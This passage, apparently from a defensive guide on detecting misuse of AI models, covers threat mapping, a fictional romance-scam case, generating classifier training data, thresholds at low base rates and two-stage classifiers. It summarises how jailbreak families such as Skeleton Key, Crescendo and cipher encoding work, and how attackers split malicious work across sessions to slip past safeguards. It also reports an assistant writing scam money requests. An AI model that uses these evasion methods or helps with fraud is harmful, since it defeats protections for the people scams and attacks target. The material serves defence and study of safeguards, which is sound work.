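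Some traditional signs of a dangerous attacker were much less informative. The number of techniques correlated at only 0.27 with the risk score, and technical skill correlated at 0.28 with the rest of the score. According to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), the least skilled actors used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. The group behind the 2025 espionage campaign scored the maximum of 100 with 30 techniques, while several low-risk actors used more. The group was distinguished by its framework for Claude Code, which let the model link the stages of an attack and choose the next step.

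ATT&CK had no entry for this kind of orchestration, which was the most important feature of the most dangerous case. The mapping alone would not have shown this gap, because all 13,873 actions fitted somewhere in the catalogue. A standard catalogue makes cases easier to compare, but the record also needs a free-text field for whatever the catalogue leaves out.

The link between lateral movement and high risk may be partly built into the score, because an investigator who sees someone moving through a victim's network will probably rate the impact higher. When Guru and colleagues removed technical skill from the score, though, the ranking of actors hardly changed. A bigger limitation for classifier design is that all 832 accounts were abusive. The analysis shows what distinguishes dangerous attackers from lesser ones, but a classifier also has to distinguish attackers from penetration testers,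 who move through networks with the owner's permission. Lateral movement may also become less useful as a marker of high risk. Techniques for use inside a network are spreading to less skilled actors, and the share of actors at medium risk or above rose from 33 percent in the first half of the year to 56 percent in the second, perhaps partly because of better detection.

Anthropic used the findings in several safeguards. It updated its classifiers to detect the highest-risk actors and extended its probes to cover high-risk behaviour found in the analysis. Probes are small detectors that typically read a model's internal activity. Anthropic is also developing signals for patterns that ATT&CK lacks, such as long autonomous execution and attacks in which the model decides where to go next. On its most capable models, new safeguards block prohibited requests, such as ransomware development, as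 they arrive. A verification programme for security professionals now covers riskier work that both attackers and defenders do. Anthropic gives no before-and-after figures for these changes, so their effect is unknown.

### A romance-scam case in full

The following case and its numbers are fictional. Over six weeks, 12 linked accounts produce 400 transcripts of romance-scam scripts. In 110 of them, the users create personas and dating profiles. In 256, they write or translate affectionate replies. Only 34 contain a request for money.

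This balance is plausible. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), which draws on interviews with 145 insiders from scam compounds, divides such scams into three stages, called hook, line and sinker. It finds that most of the labour goes into building trust before any money changes hands, and identifies those early stages as the easiest to automate. An AI provider will therefore see many flirtatious conversations but few in which the scammer tries to take money.

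| Level | What investigators found | Evidence needed to recognise it | Benign neighbours | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiers | One payment card behind 10 accounts and one proxy address behind all 12 | Account records | A translation agency whose staff share a card; other customers of the proxy | Whether the two accounts without the card belong to the group |
| Wording and format | A header with the target's age, job and mood in 310 transcripts; pet names and flattery | A single request | Novelists; dating-app developers testing dialogue; people asking whether a message is a scam | Whether the group wrote the header or bought a template that others use |
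| Method | Weeks of affection, a move to a private messaging app, a crisis, then a request for money | The history of an account, or of several linked accounts | Novelists and fraud-awareness trainers who write out a whole scam | How the group finds targets and which messages it writes without the model |
| Purpose | Taking money from people deceived about who is writing | Signs of real victims, such as pasted replies, transfer receipts or an outside tip | Dating-app developers whose users know they are talking to a machine | How many people paid, and whether the group's workers are there by choice |

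The wording is the easiest level to extract and the least useful. *Tainted Love* (2023), a systematic review of research on romance fraud, lists flattery, pet names and words such as "honest" and "sincere" as typical of scammers' messages, but sincere people write that way too. The exact text of a scam also appears in requests from its intended victims. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea* reports OpenAI's estimate that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as to run them. A filter trained on the group's messages could block someone who has pasted one in to ask whether to trust it.

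The header's layout would disappear if the group changed its template, but the group would still have to keep track of dozens of targets at once, so the tracking belongs under method.

Researchers divide the method differently, with one study covered by *Tainted Love* finding three stages and another finding four. The choice matters little as long as the provider uses the same labels for every case. MITRE (2026) now offers a common vocabulary in its Fight Fraud Framework, a counterpart to ATT&CK for financial fraud. Help Net Security's *MITRE releases a shared fraud-cyber framework built from real attack data* lists seven tactics in the framework, including monetization, which ATT&CK lacks. The description should also leave room for variation. In the Cambodian network that OpenAI disrupted, some operators used a dating persona to build trust and then offered an investment in cryptocurrency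 or gold. A classifier trained to detect stories about a sick relative would miss this approach.

The scammers differ from benign users with similar requests mostly in that they are writing to real people. A novelist usually wants both halves of the conversation, and a trainer wants the warning signs pointed out. The scammers paste in replies from 60 different people and ask how to answer. They can't easily avoid this, because the model has to read a message before it can answer it. But someone nervous about a date also pastes in messages and asks how to answer. Comparing transcripts gives stronger evidence. For example, a persona called Daniel, a widowed engineer, tells one woman that his daughter needs surgery and tells another, from a different account, that he never had children.

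OpenAI found signs of debt records, disciplinary fines and escape attempts in the Cambodian network, which suggest that some of the workers may themselves have been victims. This affects what the provider tells the authorities, but not how a request for money is labelled.

To find out why its safeguards missed the scam, the provider asks two reviewers to read the transcripts one at a time without the case file. They recognise 21 of the 400 as abusive, nearly all of them requests for money. The existing classifier had flagged 5 of those 21. When the reviewers read each account's whole history, they correctly identify 9 of the 12 accounts.

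The case therefore contains two failures. The classifier missed 16 transcripts that a careful reader could recognise as fraud, which are good candidates for new training examples. The other 379 look harmless on their own. If the provider labelled them all as fraud, the classifier could learn only the surface features they share, such as the header and the endearments, and would start flagging couples who write to each other through a translator.

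The usage policy already forbids fraud, so it needs no change. The assistant wrote 22 of the 34 requests for money and declined the rest, so the team responsible for refusals has work to do. The provider can block the payment card at once, but not the shared proxy. It can also add a temporary filter for the header. *Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection Against Large Language Model Attacks* (Swanda, Chang et al., 2025) describes how Cisco uses text-matching rules as a stopgap while it retrains its detection models. Cisco first runs each new rule against its stored prompts to see whether it would block legitimate ones. The provider's filter should have an expiry date, or it will stay in place long after the group has changed its template.

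### Matching the failure to a remedy

The blind review works for other cases too. If reviewers can recognise the abuse from the same text the classifier received, the provider should look at the training data or the threshold. If they need more of the account's history, the provider should change the classifier's input. If they have all the evidence and still disagree, the rule is probably unclear.

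| What went wrong | How to recognise it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The safeguard missed an instance of a known pattern | Reviewers recognise it from the classifier's input, and earlier cases look similar | Add varied examples and benign neighbours; check the threshold |
| A known harm took a new form | The rule clearly applies, but the method differs from earlier cases | Describe the new method and gather examples from more than one actor; update the classifier and refusals |
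| A new harm appeared | Reviewers agree that it is harmful, but no rule covers it | Write the rule first, then build safeguards to match |
| The rule is unclear | Reviewers with the same evidence disagree about whether it applies | Clarify the rule and relabel old cases before any retraining |
| The evidence is visible only across a whole account | Single exchanges look harmless, but reviewers agree once they read the history | Give the classifier the history, or signals from linked accounts |
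| The case was a one-off | It depended on circumstances unlikely to recur | Ban the account, block suitable identifiers and keep the file in case it happens again |

A case can look like a missed instance even when the safeguard worked as its designers intended. The research on venoms and toxins passed Anthropic's biological classifier largely unimpeded because the company had built it to keep novices from obtaining known weapons with catastrophic potential. Adding those transcripts as positive examples would widen the classifier's scope, and the people who write the policy should first decide whether to do that.

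Whether a harm is new can depend on the safeguard. Anthropic began finding users who wrote software for missiles and armed drones. This was a new form of weapons development, which its policy already prohibited, so the company didn't need a new prohibition to ban them. But the subject was close to new for its classifiers, and it launched new ones for weapons development and high-yield explosives.

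Classifying a case as a one-off is a forecast that may prove wrong, which is the reason for keeping the file. The decision also depends on severity. A provider can wait for a second example of an odd coupon fraud, but one credible attempt to make a virus more transmissible may justify a general change even if nobody expects another.

Changing a classifier's input is better than adding training data when the input lacks the information that separates abuse from legitimate use. One Iranian actor in Anthropic's publication broke malware projects into harmless-looking web-development tasks. Claude refused nine out of ten of the actor's openly malicious requests, but the safeguards did less well when the actor spread the work over later, smaller sessions. Training a classifier on more examples of such tasks would mainly make it flag legitimate web development.

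Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, tested whether looking across a user's sessions helps detect misuse. They simulated attackers who split the making of a phishing kit or a petrol bomb across separate sessions, and compared three detectors built on the same language model. The first judged each session alone and caught 44.6 percent of the attacks, with a precision of 96.2 percent. The second picked the 20 most suspicious messages from all of a user's sessions, judged them together and caught 72.0 percent. The third, their own system Magnet, checks each session for components of an attack, such as a fake login page or a phishing email, and adds them to a running list for that user. It flags the user when the list covers enough of what the attack requires. Magnet caught 75.0 percent, with precision only slightly below that of the single-session detector. Most of the improvement therefore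 came from looking across sessions, and much less came from Magnet's method of combining them.

Scam detection provides similar evidence. *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (2026) attributes 94 of its system's 126 correct detections to reasoning about the whole conversation instead of a single message. An early promise or claim of identity may become suspicious only when the writer exploits it much later.

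Magnet would still have trouble with the romance scammers. It groups sessions by user, so it would never compare Daniel's two life stories, which came from different accounts. It also requires experts to list the components of each attack in advance, and affection, one component of a romance scam, is part of most relationships. The provider would need to link the accounts through the payment card and look for contradictory identities, many simultaneous targets and requests for money. To limit the cost and the intrusion, it could check only accounts that a cheaper signal has already flagged, but it would then miss any scammer the signal misses.

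## Building classifier training data from a few cases

The blind review of the romance-scam case left 21 transcripts that are recognisable as fraud on their own. These are too few to train on directly, and they all come from one group. A provider can get more examples through variant generation, which uses a language model to write many new examples that resemble a few observed attacks. The research literature calls this technique proliferation.

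### One observed example of each attack

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) adapted data augmentation, the older practice of training on altered copies of real examples. They tested whether a provider that had seen a jailbreak only once could block others of the same kind. They used six families of attack, each with an altered variant to represent an attacker who changes tactics after being blocked.

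| Attack | How it works | Altered variant |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | A second model rewrites the request until the assistant complies | Adds translated words, random characters and misspellings |
| ReNeLLM | Hides the request in an unfinished table or program | Hides it in an unfinished paragraph |
| Skeleton Key | Tells the assistant to add a warning instead of refusing | Also tells it to open with a word of agreement |
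| Many-shot jailbreaking | Fills the prompt with examples of harmful answers | Uses more examples |
| Crescendo | Steers a conversation toward the harmful topic over several turns | Puts the user's messages into a simple code |
| Cipher | Encodes the request in a Caesar cipher or as character numbers | Uses Morse code |

For each family, a language model read one successful attack, summarised its strategy, and wrote a new attack that applied the strategy to a different harmful request. It made 1,000 attempts per family. Five defences then used the results. The first fine-tuned an existing misuse classifier on the new attacks and an equal number of ordinary prompts. The second had a model write text patterns that match known attacks. The third trained a much simpler classifier on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. The fourth showed the misuse classifier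 the five most similar known attacks each time it judged a prompt, and the fifth added a reminder of the assistant's principles to the user's message.

The fine-tuned classifier did best. Averaged over three assistants, it cut the success rate more than 240-fold for new attacks of the same kind and more than 15-fold for the altered variants. Most of the benefit came from the generated examples. About 12 percent of test attacks still succeeded when the researchers trained the classifier on repeated copies of the observed attacks, compared with 1.3 percent when they trained it on the results of 1,000 attempts to generate variants for each family. A more capable generator also helped, but less consistently.

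The text patterns also did well on attacks of the same kind, with a reduction of more than 15-fold from one example, but they lost much more of their effect on the altered variants, probably because of how the model wrote them. It revised each pattern up to five times to make it match one known attack and none of a fixed set of harmless prompts. This favours strings of characters peculiar to that attack, and a pattern that fits a half-written Python program won't fit a paragraph that makes the same request. A fine-tuned language model already represents the meaning of both, so it is more likely to connect them.

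All five defences raised the refusal rate on harmless queries, and the fine-tuned classifier raised it least. However, the test was easy. After training, the researchers adjusted the classifier's threshold to restore its old refusal rate. The harmless queries came from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations that also supplied the harmless training examples, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier may have partly adapted to that collection. They also used a version of WildChat filtered to remove inappropriate content, so it probably contained few harmless queries that resemble misuse, such as a novelist's request for a scene in which a swindler asks for money.

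All six attacks were public before the experiment, so it doesn't show how well the method works against attacks invented later. The method also depends on someone noticing the first few attacks after they get through. Peng and colleagues warn that rapid updates may not be enough on their own where a single answer can cause serious harm.

### From 21 transcripts to a training set

For the romance scam, staff start by writing a description of the pattern. They can take the case record's sentence about the method and narrow it to what a single exchange reveals: someone using a false identity has won a real person's trust and wants help asking that person for money under a pretext. The description also needs to exclude asking whether such a message is genuine and explaining how the trick works.

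Staff then list what must stay the same in every variant (the false identity, the real target and the request for money) and what should change (the pretext, language, task and format). Six pretexts, five languages, four tasks (writing, translating, shortening, and answering a pasted reply) and three formats give 360 combinations, and three drafts of each make 1,080 harmful examples. Without a set list of combinations, a model tends to repeat the same few stories, usually in English. Swanda and colleagues record the attack technique, harm category and generation settings with every example that Cisco's system produces, so staff can later find and remove a faulty batch.

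Each harmful example then gets a benign neighbour that keeps as much of it as possible. The table describes three pairs.

| Harmful request | Benign neighbour | What the two share | What decides the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user pastes a trusting reply from a target and wants an answer that introduces a hospital bill | The user pastes a message about a hospital bill from someone they met online and asks whether to believe it | Affection, illness, money, pasted text | Whether the user is deceiving someone or may be the one deceived |
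| The user wants a loving message with a request for a loan translated, and adds that the reader must not learn that several people write as "Daniel" | The user wants a loving message translated that asks a partner abroad for half the rent | Endearments, translation, a request for money | The stated deception |
| The user wants a reusable message about a customs fee, with blanks for each target's job and mood | A fraud-awareness trainer wants the same trick explained step by step, with the warning signs marked | The pretext, the persuasion technique, the table of jobs and moods | Whether the answer would be ready to send to a victim |

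In the third pair, the label must not depend on the word "trainer", because scammers can use it too. In some harmful examples, the user should therefore claim the messages are for training but still ask for them ready to send. The user should not mention their profession in some of the benign ones.

Someone then has to check the labels, because a model asked to generate an attack can write something else. Peng and colleagues print several variants that missed their target. In one case, the model was asked for a Skeleton Key attack about making a bomb from household items, and it wrote a request for help building an emergency warning device for a neighbourhood. If that example is labelled "attack", it teaches a classifier to block disaster planning. Even a variant that they present as faithful seems to have missed its target, since the requested topic was identity theft and the text is about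 self-harm. A second model can screen every draft, but people need to read a sample. Cisco runs continuous human review partly to notice when its automatic labels start to diverge from human judgement.

Generated sets also contain many near-duplicates, which add little information and give extra weight to the wording the generator produces most often. In *Class-RAG*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2024) at Meta show one way to thin them. For each concept, they used embedding similarity to sort the safe examples into seven groups and the unsafe examples into another seven, then kept only the most central example of each group. This reduced about 61,000 prompts to 7,050. The most central examples are also the most typical, so a provider should select some outliers by hand to keep, especially real ones.

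Suppose 700 of the 1,080 harmful drafts survive both steps, and the provider has 150 examples from each of four earlier romance-scam campaigns. The new case would then supply 700 of 1,300 examples, or 54 percent. If no campaign could supply more than a quarter of the examples, only 200 of the new ones could be used. The exact cap is a matter of judgement, but generated variants must count toward the share of the case they came from, because they rest on the same evidence. Often the better solution is to generate variants of the older cases as well.

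Finally, staff combine the new pairs with the older training data and with ordinary traffic from customers whose contracts permit this use, then train the classifier. The older data keep the classifier able to detect what it could before. The ordinary traffic is needed because the matched pairs cover only scams and innocent requests that look alike.

### Shortcuts and matched pairs

Shortcut learning happens when a model solves its training task using a feature that merely accompanies the right answer. The header with the target's age, job and mood appeared in 310 of the 400 transcripts. If the same share of the 1,080 harmful examples had it, that would be 837, and if no benign example had it, every training example with the header would be fraud. The classifier could then get most of the training data right without learning anything about deception. If 837 of 1,080 benign neighbours also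 had the header, an example with it would be equally likely to be harmful or benign, and the classifier would have to use something else. The same holds for endearments, talk of money, and the language of the request.

Test designers use the same idea in contrast sets, altering an example just enough to change its correct label. A model that relies on a shortcut labels both versions the same, so it gets one wrong. Training on such pairs penalises the shortcut directly.

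In *MEMBRANE*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how much the benign half of a pair contributes. Their guard, a language model that decides whether to block a request, consults short written notes on past attacks. They built up the notes in stages and tested each stage on ordinary chat requests and on tasks for agents (models that act through software tools). The figures are averages over plain harmful requests and six kinds of jailbreak.

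| What the guard could consult | Chat: harmful let through | Chat: benign refused | Agents: harmful let through | Agents: benign refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 52.8% | 4.3% | 36.2% | 14.3% |
| Notes on attacks only | 15.5% | 13.7% | 18.7% | 27.3% |
| Notes with room for exceptions, but no benign examples | 13.7% | 12.2% | 20.8% | 29.3% |
| Notes that pair each attack with a benign counterpart | 13.2% | 3.7% | 22.3% | 13.2% |

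Notes on attacks alone stopped many more attacks but roughly doubled or tripled refusals of benign requests. Adding a field for exceptions hardly helped without benign examples to fill it. Adding benign counterparts removed the extra refusals, with almost no loss of protection in chat and a small loss for agents. Choi and colleagues had written the benign chat requests themselves, so they also tested the system on two independent sets of harmless prompts that sound harmful. The full system refused 9.1 percent of one set, compared with 16.0 percent without the notes, and 33.5 percent of the other, harder set, compared with 56.9 percent without them.

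Matched pairs alone are not enough for training. When Choi and colleagues fine-tuned the same guard on pairs from five attacks to test it on a sixth, it refused 52.5 percent of the first harmless set and 94.1 percent of the second. The training data included benign counterparts, but they were few, and most of the data had the style of an attack. Peng and colleagues avoided many of these mistaken refusals by using thousands of ordinary prompts and adjusting the threshold.

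### The Sangfor system

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial system that automates most of these steps to update the misuse classifier of Sangfor Technologies, a Chinese security company. The authors report results on a system they built themselves, and several of them work for Sangfor.

A round begins when Sangfor's defensive staff confirm a threat that the classifier has missed. They write a description of it and attach at least 30 examples. The system then treats new forms differently from new harms.

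A new form is a familiar harmful request disguised in an unfamiliar style, such as classical Chinese. A language model uses the examples to work out rules for rewriting text in that style, including old vocabulary, allusion and literary framing. It applies the rules to plain requests from a pool of more than 50,000 harmful and 50,000 harmless ones, and each rewritten request keeps its original label. The harmful requests must span all ten of Sangfor's harm categories so that the classifier doesn't associate the style with a single topic. The harmless ones teach the classifier that classical Chinese alone doesn't indicate harm. Between 20 and 30 percent of the harmless requests must be close to the boundary with harmful requests, and the rest are ordinary.

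Text containing a new harm looks normal but concerns something the classifier wasn't trained on. For these harms, the model imitates the examples while varying topic and framing within the category. Each harmless example must cover the same topic as a harmful one, because otherwise the classifier could succeed just by recognising the topic. In one pair about gas leaks, the harmful text tells readers to switch on an extractor fan, which could ignite the gas, and the harmless text tells them to open the windows and leave.

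Each round produces about 4,000 examples, usually 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless texts in each of two languages, Chinese and English. Three language models write the examples, partly for variety and partly because each model refuses some of the requests. Another step checks every label against instructions specific to the threat. The instructions for gambling, for example, separate betting advice from academic analysis and from warnings about addiction. Examples that fail this check go back for rewriting.

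The system then selects examples based on the deployed classifier's errors. It runs the classifier eight times on each example and calls the example hard if any verdict is wrong or if average confidence is 0.8 or lower. It keeps every hard example. It also adds one easy example for every four hard ones on the label the classifier handles worse, and one for every two on the other label. In the gambling round, the published totals imply about 1,520 hard harmful examples and 560 hard harmless ones. The system therefore added 380 easy harmful examples and 280 easy harmless ones, bringing the full set to 2,740.

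The researchers tested this choice by retraining with other selections. The table gives recall and the false positive rate for gambling and for role-play, in which users ask the model to adopt a character.

| Examples used for training | Gambling: recall | Gambling: false positives | Role-play: recall | Role-play: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,000 | 96.9% | 2.0% | 97.6% | 1.4% |
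| Hard examples only | 89.9% | 8.8% | 89.4% | 3.1% |
| Hard plus easy, with the two proportions swapped | 96.6% | 8.0% | 95.3% | 1.4% |
| Hard plus easy, as in the product | 98.9% | 1.5% | 97.7% | 1.7% |

Training only on hard examples made both kinds of error more common. False positives on the gambling test's 399 harmless items rose from 6 to 35. Nearly three quarters of the hard gambling examples were harmful, so the classifier probably learned to flag the subject too readily. It also had no obvious cases to learn from. A provider that responds to an investigation by retraining only on what its classifier missed would run the same risk. The evidence for Sangfor's exact proportions is weaker, because using all 4,000 examples did about as well. Selecting examples mainly keeps the training set smaller, which matters because every round retrains the classifier from its base model on all the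 data kept so far.

Release depends on F1, a score that combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The system releases a new version if that version scores at least 95 out of 100 on the new threat and has lost no more than 5 points on any earlier one. If the score is below 90, the round starts again with new data. Anything in between gets an extra stage of reinforcement learning, which penalises missed abuse more heavily than false alarms. If the system fails twice to close a threat, it refers the threat to staff.

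A round takes about 16 hours, or 24 with the extra stage, and needs about two hours of staff time. The manual process took 40 to 90 hours per threat. Between April and June 2026, the system closed 14 of 15 new threats. The study covers six of them. On one, false claims about which country a territory belongs to, F1 rose from 22 to 99. Scores on six general safety tests hardly changed over the six rounds, so the updates don't seem to have damaged the classifier's older abilities.

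These results may overstate how well the classifier protects customers. Ming and colleagues built the main test sets from harmful items the classifier had missed and harmless ones it had wrongly flagged, which tends to lower the starting score. At least about half of the items are harmful, and precision would be lower in real traffic, where abuse is rare. To check that the gains weren't limited to Sangfor's traffic, the researchers reproduced three published attacks. The final version scored between 92 and 97 on them, but those test sets contain no harmless items, so they can't be used to measure over-blocking. The system also reads only single requests or single exchanges, so it couldn't learn the parts of a romance scam that emerge over weeks.

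### Looking up past cases instead of retraining

Sixteen hours is fast for retraining, but a provider can act sooner by storing past cases in a library that the classifier consults. For each request, Class-RAG finds the two most similar safe examples and the two most similar unsafe ones, and a fine-tuned language model reads all four before classifying the request. Adding a case takes minutes to hours, compared with days or weeks for Meta's usual retraining. On prompts unlike its training data, the classifier at first scored 0.23 out of 1 on a measure that averages precision over all levels of recall. With about 1,700 new examples in the library, some from the same source as the test, it scored 0.79.

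Blocks are easier to add this way than exemptions. When Chen and colleagues reversed every label in the library, the classifier flagged 99.5 percent of the safe prompts it had previously passed, but passed only 12 percent of the unsafe ones it had flagged. They attribute the difference to the safety training of the underlying model. A provider could therefore add the customs-fee scam in an afternoon, but adding the fraud trainer's request might not stop the false alarms about it.

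Choi and colleagues tested the two approaches on attacks that neither had seen in preparation. The fine-tuned guard let through 0.9 percent of harmful chat requests but refused between 17.5 and 20.4 percent of benign ones. The guard with a library, which kept adding cases during the test, let through 12.7 percent and refused between 3.6 and 5.4 percent. The better choice depends on the harm. The fine-tuned guard might be acceptable as a weapons classifier, but for romance scams it would turn away far too many people with innocent requests. Staff can also read a library entry and delete it if it causes trouble, whereas a mistake in a model's weights is hard to find. However, the library guard is slower. The full system took about 13 seconds per request in the researchers' set-up, and a simpler version that skips one check took a little over two.

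The assistant can consult past cases too. In *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) gave assistants a few examples of refused attacks that resembled the user's request. The average success rates of three simulated new attacks fell from 58 to 10 percent, from 53 to 20 percent, and from 13 percent to zero. The researchers checked that the assistants could still answer mathematics, programming and general-knowledge questions, but they didn't test harmless requests that resemble attacks, which a model shown only refusals is most likely to refuse by mistake.

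When a case exposes an unclear rule, the library can hold the rules themselves. *Classification is a RAG problem* (2025) applies this to hate speech. Its classifier looks up the relevant policy documents and, like OpenAI's policy-reading tool, needs no retraining when the policy changes. For most cases, a provider can use both the library and retraining, adding the matched pairs to the library on the first day and to the next training run once staff have checked them.

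### Blind spots of generated examples

Sangfor's system closed every threat except an attack in a low-resource language (one with little text available for training models). The models that wrote the training examples were weak in that language, so the examples were poor. A second round did no better, and the company's staff took over. A provider that finds romance scams in such a language will need speakers of it to write or correct the examples, and should not assume that machine-translating its English examples will cover the language.

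Generators also refuse some requests, and if they refuse to write the most harmful variants, the training data will lack the examples where a classifier miss would matter most. Using several models helps, but they may refuse the same requests. Staff should count the drafts in each cell of the grid, because a cell can be empty even when the total is 1,080.

If the harmful examples come from a generator and the harmless ones from real users, a classifier can separate them partly by style, since models make fewer typing errors and write more evenly. In the experiment by Peng and colleagues, the harmful training examples were mostly generated and the harmless ones were real. Models had also written many of the test attacks, so the test could not rule out that the classifier was relying on style. The remedy is to have the same models write both the harmful and the harmless example in each pair,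 and to include real text in both categories.

Generating more variants doesn't correct a mistake in the description they came from. If the investigator writes that the scammer invents an emergency, all 1,080 examples will contain one, and none will cover investment offers like those from the Cambodian network. The label check won't expose the omission if the checking model reads the same description, as it does in Sangfor's system. To catch such mistakes, a second investigator can write a description from the transcripts without seeing the first one. Where the two differ, staff can go back to the transcripts or to older campaigns to decide which details are part of the method and which are specific to this group.

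## Setting thresholds when abuse is rare

A trained classifier scores each exchange, and the provider chooses the threshold above which it acts. Lowering the threshold catches more abuse but also flags more legitimate users, who can account for nearly all the flags when abuse is rare.

### Precision at a low base rate

Let p be the base rate, r the recall and f the false positive rate. The classifier correctly flags a share pr of all exchanges and wrongly flags a share (1 − p)f, so

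precision = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f).

Suppose an assistant handles 10 million exchanges a day, of which 100 are abusive, and its classifier has a recall of 90 percent and a false positive rate of 0.05 percent. The classifier flags 90 abusive exchanges and about 5,000 legitimate ones, so its precision is 90 / 5,090, or about 1.8 percent. Perfect recall would raise precision only to 2.0 percent. For half the flags to be correct, the provider would have to cut false flags to 90 a day, a false positive rate of about 0.0009 percent. Confirming a rate that low takes a very large test set.

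Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this point about software that detects computer intrusions. He imagined a site that logs a million records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting about ten records. Even a detector that never missed an intrusion would need a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only 2 percent would be real. Axelsson found no experiments on how security staff cope with false alarms, but studies of power stations and paper mills suggest that most operators have stopped trusting an alarm system by the time half its alarms are false. Misuse reviewers who see mostly false flags may likewise start to dismiss real ones.

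When abuse is this rare, precision is almost proportional to the base rate. With 500 abusive exchanges a day instead of 100, the same classifier would have a precision of 8.3 percent. A provider that is unsure of its base rate is therefore about equally unsure of its precision. The provider can get better precision from the same classifier by using it only where abuse is more common, for example on exchanges already flagged by a check that uses less compute.

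### Scores from balanced training data

The romance-scam training set pairs each harmful example with a benign one. This balance helps a classifier learn, because if the data matched real traffic, the classifier could be right 99.999 percent of the time by never flagging anything. But the probabilities it learns from balanced data are correct only if half of all exchanges are abusive.

The correction uses odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it isn't. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that an exchange is abusive equal the starting odds, before anyone reads it, multiplied by the likelihood ratio. The likelihood ratio is how many times more often such text occurs in abusive exchanges than in legitimate ones. In balanced data the starting odds are 1 to 1, so a score of 0.99 implies a likelihood ratio of 99. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, the starting odds are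 1 to 99,999. Multiplying by 99 gives odds of 99 to 99,999, a probability of about 0.1 percent.

If q is the abusive share of the training data, the general rule in logarithms is

log-odds in use = log-odds of the score + log(p / (1 − p)) − log(q / (1 − q)).

For balanced data the last term is zero, and the example becomes 4.595 − 11.513 = −6.918, which converts back to a probability of 0.1 percent. An exchange would need a score of about 0.99999 to have an even chance of being abusive.

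The correction assumes that only the proportions of the two classes differ between training and use, so abusive training examples should look like real abuse and benign ones like real legitimate traffic. The matched pairs for the romance scam violate both parts of this assumption. The harmful examples mostly follow one group's method, so a scammer who works differently may get a low score. The benign examples are nearly all close to the boundary, so endearments and talk of money don't help separate fraud from legitimate requests in the training data. In real traffic, most people ask about other things, so these features would be some evidence of fraud, and the corrected probability for requests that contain them will probably be too low. Adding ordinary traffic to the training data reduces this error but doesn't remove it.

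A provider can check the result by reviewing random samples at several score levels. If 3 of 1,000 exchanges with scores near 0.99 are abusive, the probability of abuse at that level is about 0.3 percent, even if the formula gives a different figure. Correcting the scores doesn't change their order, so it doesn't help the classifier separate abuse from legitimate use. The correction matters when someone treats the score as a probability, as in a rule that refuses everything above 0.9.

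### Screening in two stages

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers guard against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They are named after their constitution, a written list of prohibited and permitted content that guides the generation of synthetic training examples. Anthropic introduced them with Claude Opus 4 in 2025 and limited them to extended help with weapons work, so they aren't meant to block single facts that are easy to find elsewhere.

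The 2025 research system used one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the reply. It refused 0.38 percent of production traffic, which would be 38,000 refusals a day in the example above, and added 23 percent to computing costs. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe its successor in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They tested it in shadow deployment, running it on live traffic and recording its decisions without acting on them. Over the month to 1 January 2026, it flagged 0.05 percent of traffic. That figure includes any real abuse, but abuse is presumably so rare that the false positive rate is almost the same.

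One change was to judge the reply together with the request, because some replies look harmless alone but are clearly dangerous when read with the question. The new classifier first reads the prompt, then keeps reassessing the exchange as the assistant writes, so it can stop a reply partway through.

The other change was to screen in two stages. The first stage uses little compute, checks every exchange and escalates the suspicious ones to a classifier that uses more. Because the first stage never refuses anything, wrongly escalating an exchange only uses some extra computing time, so the threshold can be low. In the final system it escalated about 5.5 percent of traffic. At 10 million exchanges a day, the second classifier would check 550,000 of them and the system would refuse about 5,000.

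The first stage is a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the assistant's internal activations. The assistant already produces these while writing, so the probe adds almost no computation. A score that jumped at a single word could block a harmless answer, so Cunningham and colleagues averaged the scores over 16 tokens (words or parts of words) during training and use a running average in operation. They also gave more weight in training to the places the probe scores as most likely to be harmful. Otherwise the probe would learn to give high scores to the innocent openings of exchanges that turn harmful later. For escalated exchanges, the final score weights the probe at 55 percent and the second classifier at 45 percent.

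| System | Computing cost, relative to the older design | Serious weaknesses per million red-team attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design: prompt and reply judged separately | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Request and reply judged together | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, both language models | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then probe and language model | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

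The older design refused only 0.073 percent of traffic in this comparison, so most of the fall from 0.38 percent came from something other than the new architecture, perhaps different thresholds or traffic. The clearest gain is that the final system needs about one fortieth of the computing power of the single classifier that reads whole exchanges.

The evidence on robustness is weaker. Testers tried to get detailed answers to eight dangerous questions, and a weakness counted as serious if it worked on more than five. They found one serious weakness in the final system after about 198,000 attempts and 1,700 hours, and no technique worked on all eight questions. At the older design's rate, the same number of attempts would have produced about four serious weaknesses on average, but about an eighth of the time there would have been one or none by chance. Experts outside the bounty programme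 also broke the version that uses two language models on all the questions, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes a similar monitor for cybersecurity, in which a fast classifier flags anything related to the subject and a reasoning model then judges how dangerous it is. OpenAI set the first stage to catch at least 90 percent of cybersecurity content. On a test of earlier misses and borderline cases, the second stage had a recall of 88.8 percent for replies. If the first stage missed dangerous replies as often as other cybersecurity content, the two stages would catch about 80 percent (0.90 × 0.888) of replies like those in the test. Precision on the same replies was only 24.1 percent because OpenAI chose to favour recall. Precision on live traffic could be higher, since most requests are easier to judge, or lower,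 since dangerous ones are rarer.

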